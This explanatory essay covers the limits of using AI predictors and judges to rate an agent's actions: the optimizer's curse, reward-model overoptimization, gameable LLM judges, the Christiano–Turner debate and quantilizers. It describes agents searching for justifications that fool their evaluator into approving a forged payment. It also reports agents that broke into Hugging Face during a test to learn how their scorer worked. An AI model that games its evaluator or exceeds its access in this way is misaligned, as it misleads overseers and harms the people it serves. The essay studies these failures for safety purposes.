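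Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since published a formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Its predictor is meant to approximate the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would assign given the training data. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the design relies on two choices. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor can learn why people write things without adopting their beliefs and aims. Second, training never rewards an answer for its consequences, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance.

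Consequence invariance would remove the reward for giving telephoning a 4% chance in order to get the letter sent, but the predictor would still have no results from telephone calls that nobody made. Its predictions about those calls would have to reflect that lack of data, which is why LawZero aims for cautious predictions as well as accurate ones.

The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a predictor that is dangerous despite a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. LawZero assumes that few of the predictors from which training might start do this, and that training doesn't directly push towards it. The theorem also relies on other assumptions about how training proceeds.

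The risk of many errors coinciding depends largely on whether they share a cause. Suppose a disaster requires 20 underestimates. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 is 10^−20. If one false belief would cause them all, and the oracle has a 10% chance of holding it, the chance is 10%. For example, an oracle that believes a confirmation from the supplier's own telephone number is always genuine would make the same error whenever a thief took over the line, even if it had no hidden goal. LawZero's assumptions are meant to make dangerous patterns rare, but it isn't obvious how a developer would check this for a large network.

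Theoretical work by Friedl and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, although it isn't a reply to LawZero. They prove that a capable system with enough knowledge of its environment gives true answers whenever it is honest. But a system rewarded for true answers may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. A predictor trained to explain data has less incentive to please people than one trained on their approval, but its training can still correct a dishonest pattern only where the data expose it.

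LawZero assigns searches and tool use to separate code that people can inspect. This partly answers Gwern's argument that the best question-answering systems will need to choose their own data and experiments. Some program still has to decide which experiments are worth running, but people would at least know where to look for its goals.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes the predictor as a supervisor for agents that complements safety measures for the whole system. If an agent proposes installing a software update, for example, the predictor forecasts the consequences and other code compares them with limits set in advance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent. An assistant that asks the predictor which payment its owner would rate highest, and then makes that payment, is such an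 agent. The assistant's safety also depends on the question, the list of possible payments and the limits its builders chose.

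## Actions that the oracle rates too highly

Even an honest oracle with no stake in the outcome makes mistakes, rating some actions too high and others too low. The agent picks the action with the highest rating, and an action is more likely to get that rating if the oracle has overrated it. The actions the agent takes are therefore overrated on average, even if the oracle's errors cancel out over all the actions it rates.

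### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the office assistant drafts 100 replies to a supplier, and the owner would rate every one of them 0.7. The oracle's predictions of her ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the top draft gets a predicted rating of about 0.83. The top draft's error averages about 1.5 standard deviations with ten drafts and about 3.2 with 1,000. Decision theorists call this overestimation of the chosen option the optimizer's curse.

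If the drafts differ in quality, searching still helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for ratings that equal the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the noise averages zero, then

expected quality = average + (rating − average) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of the quality and V_e the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. A reply rated 0.88 when the average is 0.7 would deserve about 0.79. The owner gets a worse email than the rating promised, but a better one than a random draft, and a longer search never lowers the expected quality.

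The curse does more harm when the oracle rates some actions more accurately than others. In this made-up example, the assistant has ten familiar replies and 100 unusual ones to choose from.

| | Familiar replies | Unusual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number considered | 10 | 100 |
| Rating the owner would give | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of the oracle's errors | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Expected top rating | 0.83 | 0.85 |
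| Top rating minus one standard deviation | 0.81 | 0.75 |

More often than not, the assistant sends an unusual reply, although every one of them is worse than every familiar one.

A perfectly calibrated oracle would avoid this, because the actions it rated 0.85 would deserve 0.85 on average. It would pull its less reliable ratings towards the average, as the formula does. But developers can check calibration only on actions that the owner has rated, and a long search finds actions unlike any of those.

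### Searches that follow the errors

Random drafting exploits the oracle's mistakes slowly. The expected error of the top-rated draft grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *n*), where *n* is the number of drafts, and reaches only about 4.9 standard deviations with a million drafts.

A search that keeps adjusting one draft to raise its rating finds overrated drafts much faster than random drafting does. Suppose an email has 20 places where the assistant can choose between two phrases. In each place, one phrase raises the oracle's rating by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.02, though the owner wouldn't care which one the assistant used. The total error of a random draft has a standard deviation of about 0.09, while the most overrated draft has an error of 0.4. Random drafting produces that draft about once in a million attempts, but the search can find it with 20 comparisons, one for each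 place.

How much an agent exploits the oracle also depends on the agent's goal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if developers train the system directly on the helper's output, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. The paper adds that the risk grows with the system's abilities, including the computing power it can use to find a weakness.

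### Scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model's preferences instead. They trained smaller reward models on these preferences, then used the smaller models to improve the answers of GPT-3 models. As they optimized harder against a small reward model, the large model's score for the answers rose at first and later fell.

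When they took the best of *n* answers, the true gain followed the formula

gain = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

*d* measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model would usually write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at around 150 candidates, the gain would disappear at about 25 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

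Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, though a slightly different formula described it. Larger reward models and more training data improved the true scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour worked like stopping training earlier, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Independent noise of the kind in the first formula can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep preferring longer ones after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates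 AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test seemed to have done so mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

Fresh ratings should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model in *k* rounds, instead of one, would add β*d* ln *k* to the true score if α and β stayed the same. This favours Christiano's counterfactual oversight, which keeps supplying new ratings of the agent's current behaviour.

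The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much searching a given amount of data can support. They again used a large model in place of people, and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

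√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the search may move from usual behaviour, measured like *d*² above. Once K passes ln M, further searching has nothing to offer and may do harm. For their smallest model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. However, ln M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%.

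Either way, the safe amount of searching grows very slowly with more data. An owner who answers two questions a day gives 730 answers in a year and 7,300 in ten. If each counted as one comparison, then under the square-root formula her assistant would gain only about 16% more from searching after ten years than after one. Both sets of experiments treat the large model's preferences as correct, so they don't cover cases where the owner's rating is wrong.

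### Language models as judges

If an assistant's oracle is an ordinary language model, the assistant relies on that model as a judge, and recent studies of such judges have mixed results. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found them a viable alternative to people for basic checks of quality and security, but didn't test whether they withstand deliberate attacks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison with human exam graders in which only the largest models agreed reasonably well with the graders, and those models tended to mark leniently. Equal leniency towards every action wouldn't change which one scores highest, but it would let more bad actions past a veto.

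Errors that vary with style are a bigger problem for an agent that searches. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports earlier findings that judges put completeness, politeness and formatting above factual correctness, and that they make systematic errors on unfamiliar kinds of material. An assistant could therefore get a higher rating for a doubtful payment by writing a tidier explanation. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites an extreme case in which systems that gave the same output to every question won surprisingly often on some automatic tests. Good average agreement with people doesn't show that a judge's highest ratings are trustworthy.

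### The dispute over maximizing ratings

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* raises this worry about his own scheme. It grants that an agent that maximizes approval seeks out actions that its overseer would misunderstand, or arguments that exploit her weaknesses instead of making an honest case.

Christiano still thinks the problem is manageable. He relies on the same protections as in his other essays: rating actions instead of consequences, making the agent's internal steps approval-directed, and using other AI systems to help notice tricks in a proposal and fix flaws in the rating process beforehand. He knows of no credible, concrete case in which maximization seems especially problematic, but he would feel more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

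Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the whole design. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he imagines a mother who can choose what her child cares about. If the child wants to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard, he has a reason to look for anything that would fool her. He has no such reason if he simply wants to work hard. The argument applies even if the child can't influence his real mother, because he only needs a plan that fools his mental model of her. So the problem remains even when the owner is hypothetical and never reads the assistant's messages.

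Turner also thinks that an agent works against itself if it searches every possible plan for the one with the top rating, because it has to guard its evaluator against the same plans its search is likely to turn up, those that fool the evaluator. He says he usually considers at most three plans himself.

The two views hardly differ when the assistant can only pay the invoice, hold it or ask the owner. Turner expects little trouble of this kind when an agent has few possible actions, because there is almost nothing to search, but serious trouble once an action can be three paragraphs of English.

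Suppose the assistant can attach a justification to a payment, and the thief who controls the supplier's telephone line has falsely confirmed the new account in a call. Some of the millions of possible justifications will present the call so convincingly that the oracle predicts a rating of 0.95 for paying. An assistant that searches for the highest rating will use one of these justifications if it finds one.

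Christiano would have a second system point out that the confirmation depends on a single telephone line. He would also have the oracle rate the step "look for wording that stops her asking about the telephone", which the owner would surely rate low. Both protections work only if a person or system recognizes the trick. Turner's preferred assistant would want the real supplier to get the money, so it would have its own reason to check the line.

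The difficulty is building an assistant that wants this. One commenter on Turner's post asked how the mother could make her child care about hard work, and training an assistant raises the same question. If developers reward it whenever the owner believes that the real supplier was paid, it may learn to want invoices that look genuine. It wouldn't look for misleading justifications, but it would pay a forged invoice that was convincing enough. Turner's design removes a motive for seeking the evaluator's mistakes, but mistakes made in training can still become part of the assistant's values.

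Another objection in the comments is that an agent that doesn't maximize will lose to one that does. Turner thinks the maximizer will lose, because maximizing wastes effort on bad ideas. The commenter replied that people also consider few plans, yet they still invent cults and crazy ideologies, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas but considered this irrelevant to his main point, which was about agents that look for them on purpose.

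Another comment suggests a compromise in which the agent evaluates its method of searching as well as the plans it finds. The invoice agent could ask the oracle how the owner would rate "write a million justifications and send the one that would please her most". She would probably hate it. This compromise is close to Christiano's idea of approving internal steps, and it would give Turner much of the restraint he wants. Christiano and Turner would still disagree about whether the agent should aim for a high rating at all.

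### Searching less

Choosing actions partly at random is not enough on its own to keep the assistant from taking overrated ones. One commenter on Turner's post proposed softmax, which makes each action's probability grow with its rating. But if probabilities are proportional to e^(rating/0.05), the assistant is about 148 times as likely to make a payment wrongly rated 0.95 as to ask its owner a question, an action rated 0.7.

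Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits the search in a more useful way. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the emails that competent human assistants would write. The agent ranks these by rating and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution:

P(action) ≤ P_trusted(action) / *q*

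If one in 100,000 trusted emails is a disaster that the oracle overrates, an agent that picks at random from the 1% the oracle rates highest has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending such an email in each decision. The same limit applies if the agent sends the highest-rated of 100 random drafts, because 100 drafts are at most 100 times as likely as one draft to include a disaster.

A limit on average divergence, like K in the formula above, is weaker. Picking from the best 1% has a divergence of about 4.6. A different agent could stay within 4.6 and still, more than a third of the time, take an action whose trusted probability is one in a million. Under the best-1% rule, an agent would take that action at most once in 10,000 decisions.

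Even so, a limit of one disaster in 1,000 decisions is far too high for an assistant that makes 200 decisions a day, because it could still cause a disaster every five days. To bring the limit below one a year, fewer than about one in seven million trusted emails could be disastrous. The limits also multiply over linked decisions, so if the agent picks each of three emails from the best 1%, a harmful series can become up to a million times as likely as if it picked from all the trusted emails. The assistant also can't do much better than the best of 100 ordinary emails, which may be enough for dealing with suppliers but not for finding a plan that no person would have thought of.

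Rating small internal steps reduces the search only if the owner judges whether each step is a good way of working. If the oracle instead predicts how much each phrase will raise the final rating, the assistant is again making the 20 comparisons that found the most overrated email. Someone also has to pay for the extra ratings. The low-level routines that the oracle doesn't rate could still search for tricks, though Christiano hopes these routines can be weaker than the overseer.

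Penalizing uncertain ratings works well in the example of familiar and unusual replies. Subtracting one standard deviation puts the best familiar reply ahead, 0.81 to 0.75. Aouad and colleagues list both pessimistic adjustments like this one and groups of reward models among the methods that can reduce over-optimization. However, the penalty also makes the assistant pass over unfamiliar actions that really are better.

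The penalty also requires a way to tell when the oracle is uncertain. Developers can use disagreement between several oracles as a sign of uncertainty, but oracles that share a mistake won't disagree about it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors in a panel of eight judges from two model families.

The assistant can also refer doubtful cases to the owner, though this takes some of her time. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that an evaluator could refuse to rate a plan it couldn't safely judge. Turner replied that the evaluator would still be open to attack unless it was robust to every possible plan. The worst email may get a high rating without being flagged as doubtful, so it would be sensible to refer emails with suspiciously high ratings too. The best of 100 random drafts usually scores about 2.5 standard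 deviations above the average. A draft that scores 4.5 standard deviations above it may be brilliant, but it's more likely that the oracle has overrated it.

Referral corrects the oracle's mistakes but not the owner's. On Arbital, Christiano suggests that developers look for an overseer's weaknesses before those weaknesses do damage. They would regularly hold arguments in which one AI system has an advantage, such as more time to think, but has to defend an obviously false claim. The owner's accountant could forge some invoices and let a system argue for paying them, while blocking the payments. If the system persuades the owner, she has found a weakness in her judgment without losing any money.
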